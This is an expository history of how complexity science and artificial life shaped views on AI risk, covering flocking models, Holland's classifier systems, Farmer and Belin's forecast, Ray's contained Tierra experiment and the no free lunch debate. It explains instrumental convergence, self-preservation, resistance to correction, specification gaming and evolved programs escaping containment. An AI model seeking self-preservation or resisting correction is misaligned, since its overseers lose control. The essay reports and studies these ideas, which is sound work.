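# How complexity science and artificial life shaped doubts and fears about advanced AI, 1984 to 2026

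## Background: complexity science, artificial life and AI alignment

Complexity science is the study of systems, such as economies, ecosystems, immune systems and brains, whose many interacting parts produce collective behaviour that is hard to infer from the parts alone. Artificial life, a neighbouring field named in the 1980s, is the attempt to build and study lifelike processes in software, robots or chemistry. Researchers from both fields, many of them at or around the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, have disagreed about artificial intelligence for about forty years. Some doubted that machines would become generally intelligent. Others thought it possible but rejected the standard account of how such machines would become dangerous, and a few warned of danger before there was a research field devoted to it. Alignment is now the name for both that field and the problem it studies, which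 is how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend.

### A worked case: flocking

A flock of starlings turns together although no bird leads it. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) animated a flock on a computer without drawing each bird's path by hand. Each simulated bird, or "boid", followed three rules in order of priority: avoid hitting nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. No part of the program represented the flock as a whole. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, which made a scattered flock collapse inward all at once. The flocking became convincing only when each boid responded just to its neighbours. Local rules also let a flock split to pass an obstacle, which it could not do if every bird followed one leader.

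In 1995 a group around the physicist Tamás Vicsek got by with a single rule. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated particles moving at constant speed v across a square. At each time step a particle takes the average heading θ of all particles within a distance r, itself included, and adds a random error:

θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

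The error Δθ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −η/2 and η/2, so η measures the noise. The particles copy their neighbours' direction exactly when η = 0, but their directions are random and independent of their neighbours' when η reaches 2π.

Following 300 of these particles takes 900 numbers, two coordinates and a heading for each. Finding out whether they have formed a flock takes one:

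vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N v)

This formula adds the velocities as arrows and divides the length of the sum by the length it would have if every arrow pointed the same way. Random arrows mostly cancel, so vₐ is close to 0 (about 0.05 for 300 particles), while a perfectly aligned flock gives 1. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter. In the simulations the particles started with random positions and headings. At low noise, sparse particles formed small groups that moved in different directions, while dense particles all ended up moving in the same direction, which the rule did not favour over any other. More noise destroyed the order, at a critical value of about 2.9 for a density of 0.4 particles per unit of area. Someone who knows the noise and the density can therefore predict whether a large group of particles will flock, without tracking any of them.

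Vicsek and colleagues wrongly reported that order sets in gradually as the noise falls. *Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model* (2020) notes that it sets in with a jump, and *Deciphering long-range order in active matter* (2023) traces the error to early simulations too small to show the jump clearly. The correction did not change the order parameter.

A real starling responds on average to its nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away they are, whereas both of the older models define a neighbour by distance. Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues reported this in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), after photographing flocks above Rome's main railway station and reconstructing the positions of up to 2,600 birds in three dimensions. In simulated predator attacks, flocks with the distance rule usually broke up, most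 often into five pieces, while flocks with the fixed-number rule most often stayed whole. A model with the wrong local rule can still produce a believable flock, so a believable flock is rather weak evidence for the rule behind it.

Physicists have also modelled flocks using data on real birds. *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds* (2011) starts from measured correlations between neighbouring starlings and builds the least structured model that fits them. The model correctly predicted how alignment spreads through entire flocks, with no free parameters.

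### Emergence, adaptation and artificial life

Replacing 900 numbers with one is an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables that are still enough to predict the system's behavior. Emergence is the appearance of higher-level properties that one can describe and predict without tracking the lower-level parts. Flocking is emergent in this sense, and vₐ is the summary variable that measures it.

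The standard example from physics is a fluid. In principle one could follow the position and momentum of every molecule, but engineers make reliable predictions using bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) acknowledge that emergence has no single accepted definition. They require at least a compressed description that still predicts the system's behavior, but do not consider this sufficient. They also want an account of the local mechanism, since an impressive result at the level of the whole does not establish emergence. They do not require suddenness, so a flock could be emergent by their standard whether its order appeared gradually, as physicists once believed, or suddenly.

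Other definitions are stricter. The *complex system* entry in the Santa Fe Institute's online glossary requires that a system have no central control and that its behaviour as a whole be too complex for anyone to explain or predict from the sum of its parts. Taken literally, the second requirement would exclude flocking, because anyone can predict the flock by running Vicsek's rule on a computer. It is safer to require only that the behaviour be hard to infer from the parts, as the flock is hard to infer from reading the rule. According to the Institute's *complexity* entry, the word has no rigorous meaning outside a specific context.

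A complex adaptive system is a complex system whose parts learn or evolve in response to one another. Traders in a market, for example, change their rules because other traders have changed theirs, whereas Vicsek's particles always follow the same rule. The computer scientist John Holland, who did much to establish the idea at Santa Fe, listed economies, ecosystems, immune systems and the central nervous system as examples in a 1993 working paper. In another paper that year, he added embryos and computer networks, and acknowledged that the common label expressed an intuition that general principles govern them all. Arguments that apply lessons from ecosystems to AI depend heavily on that intuition.

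Adaptation also changes the mathematics needed to study a system. In *Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland describes systems that, to keep functioning, must go on adapting to an environment of perpetual novelty, and he names artificial intelligence among the fields that encounter them. Traditional tools are designed to find a fixed point, a state where the system settles, but in an adaptive system the best strategy may become a poor one once everyone else has adjusted to it.

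Artificial life began with the complaint that biology has only one example to study, the carbon-based life of Earth. The computer scientist Christopher Langton, who organised the field's first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987, proposed making other examples. He restated the method about a decade later in *A New Definition of Artificial Life*. While biologists take an organism apart from the top down, artificial life researchers start with a large population of simple machines and let them interact, with no global controller, until lifelike behaviour emerges. Many of these researchers hope for open-endedness, a process's capacity to keep producing new and increasingly complex things without a fixed goal.

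Langton defended what the field calls its strong claim, that people will eventually create real life in machines rather than only simulate it. An ordinary artefact has the purpose its maker gave it, whereas an organism's purpose is its own. But the mathematician John von Neumann had proved in the late 1940s that a machine can reproduce itself, and Darwin had explained how purpose can arise through natural selection without anyone intending it. From these two ideas, Langton argued that people could build machines whose descendants evolve purposes of their own. Alignment researchers would recognise this route to artificial life as a description of the problem they work on, because the machines' purposes could differ from those their makers intended.

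### The Santa Fe Institute

George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had the idea for an institute long before he had the means to create one. *Conception to birth*, the institute's own history, by German, traces the idea to the summer of 1956, when Cowan gave a talk on entropy and human society to an audience of humanists who did not much like it. In 1982 he began weekly discussions with senior colleagues at the laboratory about a new centre for questions that fell between academic disciplines. The group included Stirling Colgate, Nick Metropolis, Herb Anderson, Peter Carruthers and Richard Slansky. Two physicists from outside the laboratory, David Pines and the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann, also joined.

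The group incorporated in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute, because a treatment centre for alcoholics already had the name "Santa Fe Institute". Cowan later bought the name for $5,000. Pines recalled that the group wanted to work on problems that cut across many fields, such as human behaviour and cognition, and that universities were badly equipped to support such work. In autumn 1984, some 60 invited scientists heard the plan at two workshops.

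The founders hoped for an endowment of about $250 million and a graduate school, but the budget for 1985 was $83,000 and the school never opened. The institute hosted visitors and workshops instead, including a two-week meeting on complex adaptive systems in 1986 that helped bring in Holland and the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Artificial intelligence was a candidate topic for research networks in those years, but according to German, none of the networks became fully established. Economics did better, thanks to $1 million from the bank Citicorp.

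### The alignment picture

Alignment researchers start from a different object. Their standard picture has a single capable system that forecasts the consequences of its actions and picks whichever action best serves an objective. In the notation of decision theory, it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Here P is the system's forecast of what will follow from the action, and U is the objective, a score for every possible outcome. The sum runs over all the outcomes. The system's capability depends on the quality of P and of its search for good actions, while U specifies its goal.

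This separation makes the orthogonality thesis plausible. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, since U can stay the same however much the forecasts and the search improve. It is a claim about what is possible, not about which goals a real training process is likely to produce. Anyone who thinks that a mind's goals and understanding must develop together rejects the separation itself.

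Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips can both use more computing power, and neither can pursue its goal once it is switched off. Plans that gather resources and prevent interference will therefore serve most goals well, even if nobody designed the system to preserve itself. The argument is strongest for systems that plan far ahead and can act on the world, and weaker for those that answer a question and stop. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its present name in 2012.

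The remaining difficulty is writing down U. Nobody can list everything people care about, so designers use a stand-in that tracks it in familiar situations, and a powerful search tends to find situations where the stand-in fails to track it. If a cleaning robot earns points for each gram of dirt it picks up, its best plan may be to tip the dirt out and collect it again. Satisfying the literal objective while defeating its purpose is called specification gaming. Training can also cause a separate problem, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its designers rewarded but behaves as if it had learned the rewarded goal until circumstances change.

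Together, these arguments raise the worry that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. Researchers trained to study flocks and markets are likely to object to the first step, which assumes a single agent with a fixed utility function U, because a flock has no utility function and an economy has many that keep changing.

Much of the recent argument concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program with as many as trillions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, reason and act. Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, training data and computing power. Prediction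 error falls fairly smoothly as these grow, which gave companies a reason to pay for larger models before they knew what the models could do. Krakauer and colleagues observe that many people were surprised that next-word prediction led to syntax, computer code and factual recall. Whether such abilities count as emergent has been disputed since 2022.

### Who belongs, and what counts as influence

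A person belongs to the tradition if they trained or worked in complexity science or artificial life, or if they argue explicitly from those fields' concepts. David Krakauer, the Santa Fe Institute's president, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist there, qualify on both counts. An AI safety researcher with no such background can qualify by reasoning from phase transitions or ecosystems, but merely using the word "emergent" is not enough. Nor is doubting LLMs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun are prominent critics of scaling, but they come from other intellectual traditions and are included only for comparison.

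The word "sceptic" causes confusion in these disputes because it covers two different doubts. Capability scepticism is doubt that a given kind of AI will reach general or human-level intelligence. Threat-model scepticism is doubt that even a very capable AI would become dangerous in the way alignment researchers describe. Both are separate from concern, the belief that AI could do grave harm, and one person can hold any combination of the three. For example, someone can consistently think that LLMs will never be generally intelligent, that the lone power-seeking agent is unrealistic, and that millions of mediocre programs interacting in markets could still do grave harm.

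Claims of influence need similar care. The strongest grade is documented lineage, where a citation, a teacher, a job or an acknowledgement connects one piece of work to another. A borrowed concept is weaker, because the idea clearly came from another field but no record ties it to a particular person or work there. The weakest is resemblance, where two pieces of work are alike but there is no evidence of contact between them.

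The flocking papers include an example of each. Ballerini and colleagues cited an existing flocking model and changed how its particles choose their neighbours, which is lineage. Vicsek and colleagues based their alignment rule on the way neighbouring atoms line up in a magnet, with noise in place of temperature, which is a borrowed concept. Their rule is also very similar to the velocity matching that Reynolds had published eight years earlier, but the preprint does not cite Reynolds, so on that evidence the connection is only a resemblance. A letter or a conference programme could still show a stronger connection.

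## 1987 to 1994: Artificial life researchers warn about evolving machines

The commercial success of AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies a long list of if-then rules collected from specialists such as doctors or geologists. Artificial life researchers, who wanted to build organisms, thought this was a poor way to build minds, but they left open whether machines could become intelligent. At almost the same time, members of this small group warned about evolving machines.

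### Objections to the AI of the 1980s

In *Artificial Life*, an essay he revised in 1992 or later, Langton argued that early AI researchers chose the wrong method. They looked to natural intelligence for a mechanism, but nobody knew how brains produce it. After a brief interest in neural networks, they turned to the only other method they had for generating complicated behaviour, the ordinary computer program, which carries out one instruction at a time under central control. Langton saw no demonstrable relation between this method and nature's. He also thought it led researchers to focus on a program's final answer rather than on continuous behaviour, which is what needs explaining in an animal. Because the parts of a living thing all act at once, he doubted that any method but his bottom-up one would succeed.

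Langton also drew on the theory of computation. Alan Turing had proved that no program can decide whether every possible program will eventually halt, and later work extended the result to any non-trivial property of a program's future behaviour. Langton concluded that the only way to find out what some machines do is to run them. Designers who cannot predict a machine's behaviour from its specification also cannot be sure in advance that it is safe. The theorem applies to arbitrary programs, though, and engineers do prove properties of particular programs that they have written with proof in mind. Langton also suspected that most natural phenomena have no description simpler than the mechanism that generates them, but the flock, with its single order parameter, is a counterexample.

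John Holland had seen AI researchers lose interest in learning. In 2006 he told Husbands, in *An Interview with John Holland*, that his colleagues had pushed adaptation aside in favour of symbolic logic within about a year of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, AI's founding event. He thought this neglect had held the field back. By about 1990 it was becoming obvious that expert systems were "very brittle", working on the cases their designers had foreseen but failing badly just outside them.

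Holland's remedy was the classifier system. He and his co-authors wrote in 1986, in a passage that Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, quotes, that such systems could perform and learn without the brittleness of most expert systems. A classifier system has a population of rules and a shared list of messages, each a short string of 0s and 1s. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that may also contain the symbol #, which matches either digit, so 1#0 matches both 100 and 110. On each cycle, sensors put messages about the surroundings on the list. Every rule whose condition matches a message then offers to post a message of its own, which may trigger further rules or move a motor. The matching rules compete by bidding. In a common version,

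bid = c × strength × specificity

Here c is a small constant, strength is a running record of how useful the rule has been, and specificity is the fraction of symbols in its condition that are not #. If c is 0.1, a rule with the condition 1#0 and a strength of 90 bids 0.1 × 90 × 2/3 = 6.

The winning rules post their messages and pay their bids to the rules whose messages triggered them. Holland named this procedure the bucket brigade. Suppose that rule A triggers rule B, and B's action earns a reward of 20. B pays 6 to A and keeps 14, so its strength rises and it bids more next time. B's strength levels off at 300, when its bid of 20 equals its reward. A then receives 20 every time, although it never earned the reward directly. The procedure thus credits the rule that set up the success without a programmer having to identify it.

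Now and then a genetic algorithm, also invented by Holland, picks strong rules as parents, splices part of one string onto part of another, occasionally changes a symbol at random, and replaces the weakest rules with the offspring. If a new rule is bad, it loses strength and the rest of the system keeps working. A general rule such as 1## can cover situations for which no better rule exists yet, and a more specific rule of equal strength will outbid it where an exception applies.

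The MacArthur Foundation's *About John's Work* credits Holland with solving two practical problems this way: how to learn behaviour instead of programming it in, and how to test new behaviour without a breakdown. This overstates his success. Researchers found the full system complicated and struggled to get the performance he had envisaged, and interest faded until simpler versions appeared in the 1990s. Holland's account of what machines lacked has held up better than his solution. In the 2006 interview he complained that there was still no decent Go program, and said such problems needed something like the human ability to recognise patterns and learn from them. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, did learn its patterns, though it used neural networks and a search procedure rather than Holland's system.

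Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who later became known for sceptical forecasts about AI, objected instead to the internal model. A typical research robot of the time used its sensors to build a map, planned a route on the map and then moved, by which time the room might have changed. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks described robots that had no central map or planner and relied on fresh sensor readings. They had layers of simple control, each running from sensors to motors. The lowest layer moved the robot away from nearby obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept working if the higher one failed.

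Brooks also argued from evolution, which took far longer to produce animals that move and sense than to get from those animals to language and reasoning. He inferred that the later steps must be fairly easy after the earlier ones. This inference is not very secure, because the time natural selection took is a poor guide to what engineers will find hard. His robots did show that useful behaviour in a cluttered office needs much less internal description of the world than most of his colleagues had assumed. Langton's essay lists two of Brooks's papers in its references.

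### Farmer and Belin's forecast

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer in Santa Fe, wrote for a symposium in honour of Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday. At the symposium, Gell-Mann had asked where current efforts would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, answered that by then people would probably have created organisms that reproduce and evolve into something their designers never built. They thought the effect on humanity and the biosphere could exceed that of nuclear weapons. They thanked Langton and Holland for comments on the paper.

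Farmer and Belin gave eight criteria for life, including self-reproduction, a metabolism and the ability to evolve, and they treated life as a matter of degree. Computer viruses already met most of the criteria, but they evolved only when a human programmer rewrote them, because almost any random change broke the code. Genetic engineering was another route to artificial life, and it might eventually change the intelligence of human children.

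Their timetable separated hardware from software. They put the brain at about 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of 10¹² bits per second. Computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, so they expected machines to match the brain by about 2025. At that rate, even an error of a factor of 1,000 in the estimate would move the date by only twenty years. Software was harder to predict. It would have to learn, write other programs and pursue goals in poorly specified surroundings. They expected artificial life to emerge fully by about 2050 if a few conceptual breakthroughs were enough, and later if they were not.

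The forecast covers 2040 to 2090, so nobody can check it yet. The hardware prediction has held up, since graphics chips passed a trillion operations per second long before 2025. Software has developed somewhat differently. LLMs learn and write programs, but companies build each new version, and the models do not reproduce and evolve in the wild as Farmer and Belin imagined.

The most original part of the paper explains why such organisms would evolve quickly. In Darwinian evolution, mutations are random and mostly harmful, and nothing an animal learns in its lifetime reaches its offspring's genes. The French naturalist Lamarck had wrongly believed that animals pass on traits they acquire, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Farmer and Belin pointed out that human culture does work this way, because people pass on what they have learned. In perhaps 50,000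 years, culture had given people the means to reach the Moon and to destroy life on Earth.

Artificial life would extend the same mechanism to bodies. In Farmer and Belin's version, the giraffe realises that a longer neck would be useful and engineers one into its offspring. At first people would redesign the machines for commercial reasons, as they already redesign cars. Later the machines could alter their own designs, and they would get better at it as they became more intelligent.

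Alignment writers later made that last step central and called it recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good had already described it in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Farmer and Belin described a faster-evolving lineage, spread over many generations and many designers, and did not try to calculate how quickly the gains would compound. Foresight helps only a designer who can predict what a change will do. They conceded that the difficulty of prediction was the real limit for carbon-based life, because genes act together and the effect of altering one is hard to anticipate. The same difficulty could slow a machine that tries to improve itself.

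Farmer and Belin argued that economic and political pressure would produce artificial life whether or not scientists studied it. The same pressure would drive it towards abilities equal or superior to ours, which might bring it into competition with people. They feared military uses most. Governments had found it extremely difficult to agree to dismantle nuclear weapons, even though those weapons stay where their owners put them. Self-reproducing weapons might be impossible to dismantle even after everyone had agreed to do so. Farmer and Belin illustrated the danger with Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two sides in an arms race give their satellites autonomy and then the power to reproduce, until the satellites form a hostile ecology that nobody on the planet can control.

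In the danger Farmer and Belin described, selection can produce self-preservation without foresight. If some self-copying machines are harder to remove than others, those are the ones that leave descendants. In the argument from instrumental convergence, by contrast, a machine protects itself because it plans ahead. Even if AI systems do not plan in this way, selection could still produce self-preservation, a possibility that some AI safety researchers have taken up again since 2022.

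Farmer and Belin were more hopeful about values than most alignment researchers. They observed that people would determine the "innate drives" of artificial organisms, at least at first. This is close to the problem of choosing an objective, but they proposed no method for doing it. They also suggested that very high intelligence "might result in enlightened behavior" beyond anything humans can conceive, though according to the orthogonality thesis, nobody can count on that. Farmer and Belin did not regard the replacement of humanity as a disaster in itself. They thought that shunning artificial life without deeper thought showed "a shallow anthropocentrism", and that people could be proud of their successors if those successors were wise, an outcome many alignment researchers would call a failure.

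Farmer and Belin wanted treaties to suppress military applications before anyone built them. They also wanted the technology put to productive uses, and more study of artificial life so that people could guide its emergence. For laboratory work they endorsed containment, citing a program by their colleague Steen Rasmussen whose evolving code could not reach the computer's operating system. They wrote that all responsible researchers in the field followed such a protocol. They did not say how a treaty would work or who would check compliance. Most later proposals have nevertheless included the idea of acting before the weapons exist.

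In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin trace this worry to an 1863 newspaper letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. He argued that we "are ourselves creating our own successors" and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. Farmer and Belin's argument resembles his, but they do not cite him.

### How Thomas Ray contained Tierra

Farmer and Belin thought the central problem of artificial life was to make self-reproducing patterns robust enough to evolve towards ever greater complexity. Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware, solved the first half of the problem at about the time they were writing. He wanted to put a self-copying program into a computer's memory, add errors and let natural selection act.

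According to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992), Ray originally planned to evolve programs in the native code of an isolated personal computer, with a label reading "containment facility" and metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. The plan was still alarming, because someone could have carried the programs out through carelessness or malice. In November 1988 a Cornell student had released the Internet Worm, a self-copying program that brought computing at many universities and laboratories to a standstill although it could not evolve. Among Ray's programs, selection would have favoured those that were hardest to eradicate.

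Ray visited the artificial life group in New Mexico in October 1989. Levy reports that Langton and Farmer suggested simulating an imaginary computer, or virtual machine, inside the real one, and writing the organisms in a language that only the virtual machine could run. An organism taken out of it would be a file that did nothing. Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, does not mention this advice and recalls a different worry, that random changes to computer code would produce only junk. But Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, gives the risk of escape as the most urgent reason for using a virtual machine. Ray's motive is therefore well documented, but the credit to Langton and Farmer rests on Levy's account.

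Ray gave up very little by containing his programs, because the simulated computer also let him design a language that could survive mutation. Containing a system that has to act on the outside world to be useful would mean giving up much more.

### From ancestor to cheaters

Ray named the simulated computer Tierra, Spanish for Earth. Its memory, called the "soup", usually held 60,000 instructions. Each organism was a short program with its own simulated processor, and a routine called the slicer ran each processor briefly in turn. Processor time stood in for energy, and memory for living space.

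Two features make the language tolerant of errors. First, it has only 32 instructions, close to the size of the genetic code. Ordinary machine languages have vastly more because they build numbers into their instructions. Second, a jump in Tierra finds its target by pattern, whereas in most machine code it goes to an exact numbered address. The jump carries a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1, and the processor searches nearby for the complementary pattern. A jump with 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which find each other by matching shapes.

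Ray wrote the first organism, called the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. Then it copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy, which receives its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps and later ones take 813. Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it also flips some bits at random elsewhere in the soup.

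Once organisms fill about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing them. It takes them from the top of a queue, which newborns join at the bottom. Errors move an organism up the queue, and successfully executing certain difficult instructions moves it down. The reaper therefore removes badly flawed programs early, but it eventually removes good ones too.

Ray expected to spend years improving the design, but the first run, on the night of 3 January 1990, made that unnecessary. An organism appeared that multiplied even though its 45 instructions were too few for it to copy itself on its own.

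A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor's copying section starts with the pattern 1100. If the third symbol changes, the pattern becomes 1110, which marks the end of the organism. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring have no copying section. But Tierra only stops organisms from writing in each other's memory, not from reading and running each other's code. When the offspring search for a copying section, they find a neighbour's and run it. These parasites copied themselves quickly and spread until hosts became scarce. Then their searches failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue for deletion, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts with 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until a parasite with 51 instructions overcame their resistance.

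Later hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites in turn. A hyper-parasite has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. When a parasite's processor enters the hyper-parasite's copying section, control never returns to the parasite. The hyper-parasite's code replaces the location and length stored in that processor with its own, so the processor then copies the hyper-parasite instead. This drove the parasites to extinction.

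The surviving programs were closely related, and a smaller type with 61 instructions evolved among them. It could reproduce only beside a similar neighbour, because each program depended on the next to catch a jump and pass it on. Finally, a program of just 27 instructions, which Ray called a cheater, occupied the space between two of these cooperators. It intercepted the jump and loaded its own location and length into the processor, so its neighbours copied it.

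### What Ray had not planned

Ray did not write any of these strategies into the ancestor. They evolved through selection, and all of them depend on his rule that every organism's code is open to its neighbours. He had not foreseen these consequences of the rule.

Switching off mutation did not stop evolution either, because parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it from one organism to another. "I was no longer in control," Ray wrote in 1993. That was partly showmanship, since Ray could have switched off the computer, and in later ecological experiments required the organisms to breed true. The episode still shows the risk of assuming that a process has only one cause.

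The evolved code could also be strange. One type of organism lost the marker at its end and instead calculated its length by measuring from its beginning to a pattern in its middle and doubling the result. Another, found after a run of fifteen billion instructions, used a technique familiar to human programmers, but Ray said nobody would write it in that form unless "very intoxicated".

Ray's system rewarded programs only for leaving copies of themselves, and the parasites did so by a route he had not intended. This was not an early case of specification gaming, because Ray had set no task for them to subvert. Specification gaming would become a problem for anyone who wanted evolved programs to do useful work, as Ray hoped they eventually would. His 1991 paper quotes the theorist Peter Cariani, who thought that devices that evolve their own standards of success would be of little use for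 human purposes, because "their evaluatory criteria might well diverge" from ours.

### Where the evolution stalled

Over longer runs, the programs changed in bursts. When Ray's settings favoured neither small nor large programs, communities of programs around 80 instructions long lasted for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. The mixture kept shifting after that, but Ray had not seen another lasting move to substantially larger sizes in runs of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions.

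Two communities that did drift towards longer programs died out, perhaps because longer programs suffer more copying errors. At the usual error rates, an 80-instruction program suffers 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, and a 1,000-instruction program suffers 0.4 to 1. Ray thought the genomes had "melted". In one run set up to favour size, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions, though a longer program is not necessarily more complex.

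By Ray's definition, a living system must replicate itself and be capable of open-ended evolution. Tierra plainly met the first condition, and Ray claimed it met the second, but in 1993 Ray was still hoping for many-celled organisms, nervous systems and a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that Ray dated to about 600 million years ago. Ray told Levy that more complex creatures would need computers several orders of magnitude more powerful. The design of Tierra's world may have mattered as much as computing power. Its memory is uniform and processor time arrives steadily, so once the organisms had found ways to copy faster and exploit each other, they had little else to adapt to.

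Farmer and Belin's warning depends on evolution continuing, and Tierra supports only part of it. Tierra's programs began exploiting each other within minutes, without anyone wanting them to, but they did not begin to evolve towards intelligence. Ray still wrote in 1993 that if machine intelligence was possible, evolution was the most promising way to achieve it.

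## 1994 to 2003: Limits on general problem-solvers, and goals for many agents

Holland and Ray both relied on evolution as a general method for finding useful rules or, perhaps one day, a mind. At the Santa Fe Institute, David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* (1995) that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Writers on AI have since used the result to argue that general intelligence is impossible, but that does not follow. By 1999 Wolpert had moved to NASA's Ames Research Center, where he studied what goal to give each of many learning machines so that the group as a whole does something useful.

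### The no free lunch theorems

A search algorithm, in this setting, is any rule that takes the points tried so far and the values found there, and picks a new point to try. Holland's genetic algorithm is one example. Another is hill-climbing, which keeps moving to the best nearby point. Let E(Φ | f, m, A) be the expected performance of algorithm A on function f after it has tried m different points. The theorem is that

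Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = the same constant for every A

where the sum runs over every possible function f and gives each one equal weight. Performance can be any measure of the values found. Computing time does not count.

A row of three points, each holding a 0 or a 1, can show why this is true. There are 2³ = 8 possible functions. Each of the three searches below tries two points, starting with point 1, and its score is the number of 1s it finds. The "fixed" search always tries point 2 next. The "neighbour" search tries point 2 if point 1 holds a 1, and point 3 if it holds a 0. The "contrary" search does the opposite of the "neighbour" search.

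| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Fixed | Neighbour | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each search finds one 1 on average, as would any other search. Of the four functions with a 1 at point 1, two have a 1 at point 2 and two have a 1 at point 3. The same is true of the four functions with a 0 at point 1. The first value therefore gives no information about the others, so using it to choose the second point doesn't help.

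Now suppose the world never produces 010 or 101, the two functions in which neighbouring points always differ. Over the other six functions, the neighbour search finds seven 1s, the fixed search six and the contrary search five. The neighbour search does best because its rule fits the remaining functions.

According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling the points always leaves the set unchanged. The set of six fails this test because shuffling can turn 110 into 101, which is missing from the set. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets that can be made from the eight functions pass. Igel and Toussaint show that such sets are a negligible share of all sets, and they think the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be among them.

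It would be easy to conclude that the theorem has no practical importance. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that nobody should read it as a claim that all functions really are equally likely. But he adds that knowing the world is not uniform does not, by itself, tell anyone which algorithm to use. If the world left out 001 and 110 instead, it would be just as far from uniform, and the contrary search would win by seven to five. In general, an algorithm's expected performance is

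Σ P(f) × E(Φ | f, m, A)

where P(f) is the probability that the world produces f. A good algorithm is one that fits P(f), so someone has to make an assumption about P(f).

Wolpert had proved a similar theorem for learning from data. Scientists often choose between methods by holding back some of their data and seeing which method predicts it best. The theorem implies that, averaged over all possible worlds, choosing the method that predicts it worst would work equally well on new cases. No scientist would work that way, so Wolpert infers that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary from the Santa Fe Institute's press, call the theorems "absolutely infuriating". They suspect that a great many papers would never appear if their writers had to explain how they got around the theorems.

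### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, attacked I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the no free lunch theorem establishes this as a fact (quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, 2017). He considered human intelligence specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

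Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the reply. He co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and did much to start the alignment field. His main answer to the theorem was that the actual world is not a random draw from all functions, and he illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. Under a rule that goes back to Laplace, someone who has seen M heads and N tails should expect heads next with probability

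(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After a thousand heads and no tails, this gives about 0.999. Someone who thinks every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, which is the theorem's assumption, must still say 0.5, because under that assumption nobody can learn anything from earlier flips.

Yudkowsky then ranked some methods of prediction by how much they can learn. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works on coins with other biases. But it cannot detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person sees at once. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours sequences a short computer program can generate, would eventually learn any pattern that a short enough program can generate, though no real computer can run it. Generality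 in this sense is a matter of degree, and the theorem does not imply that humans are the most general learners possible.

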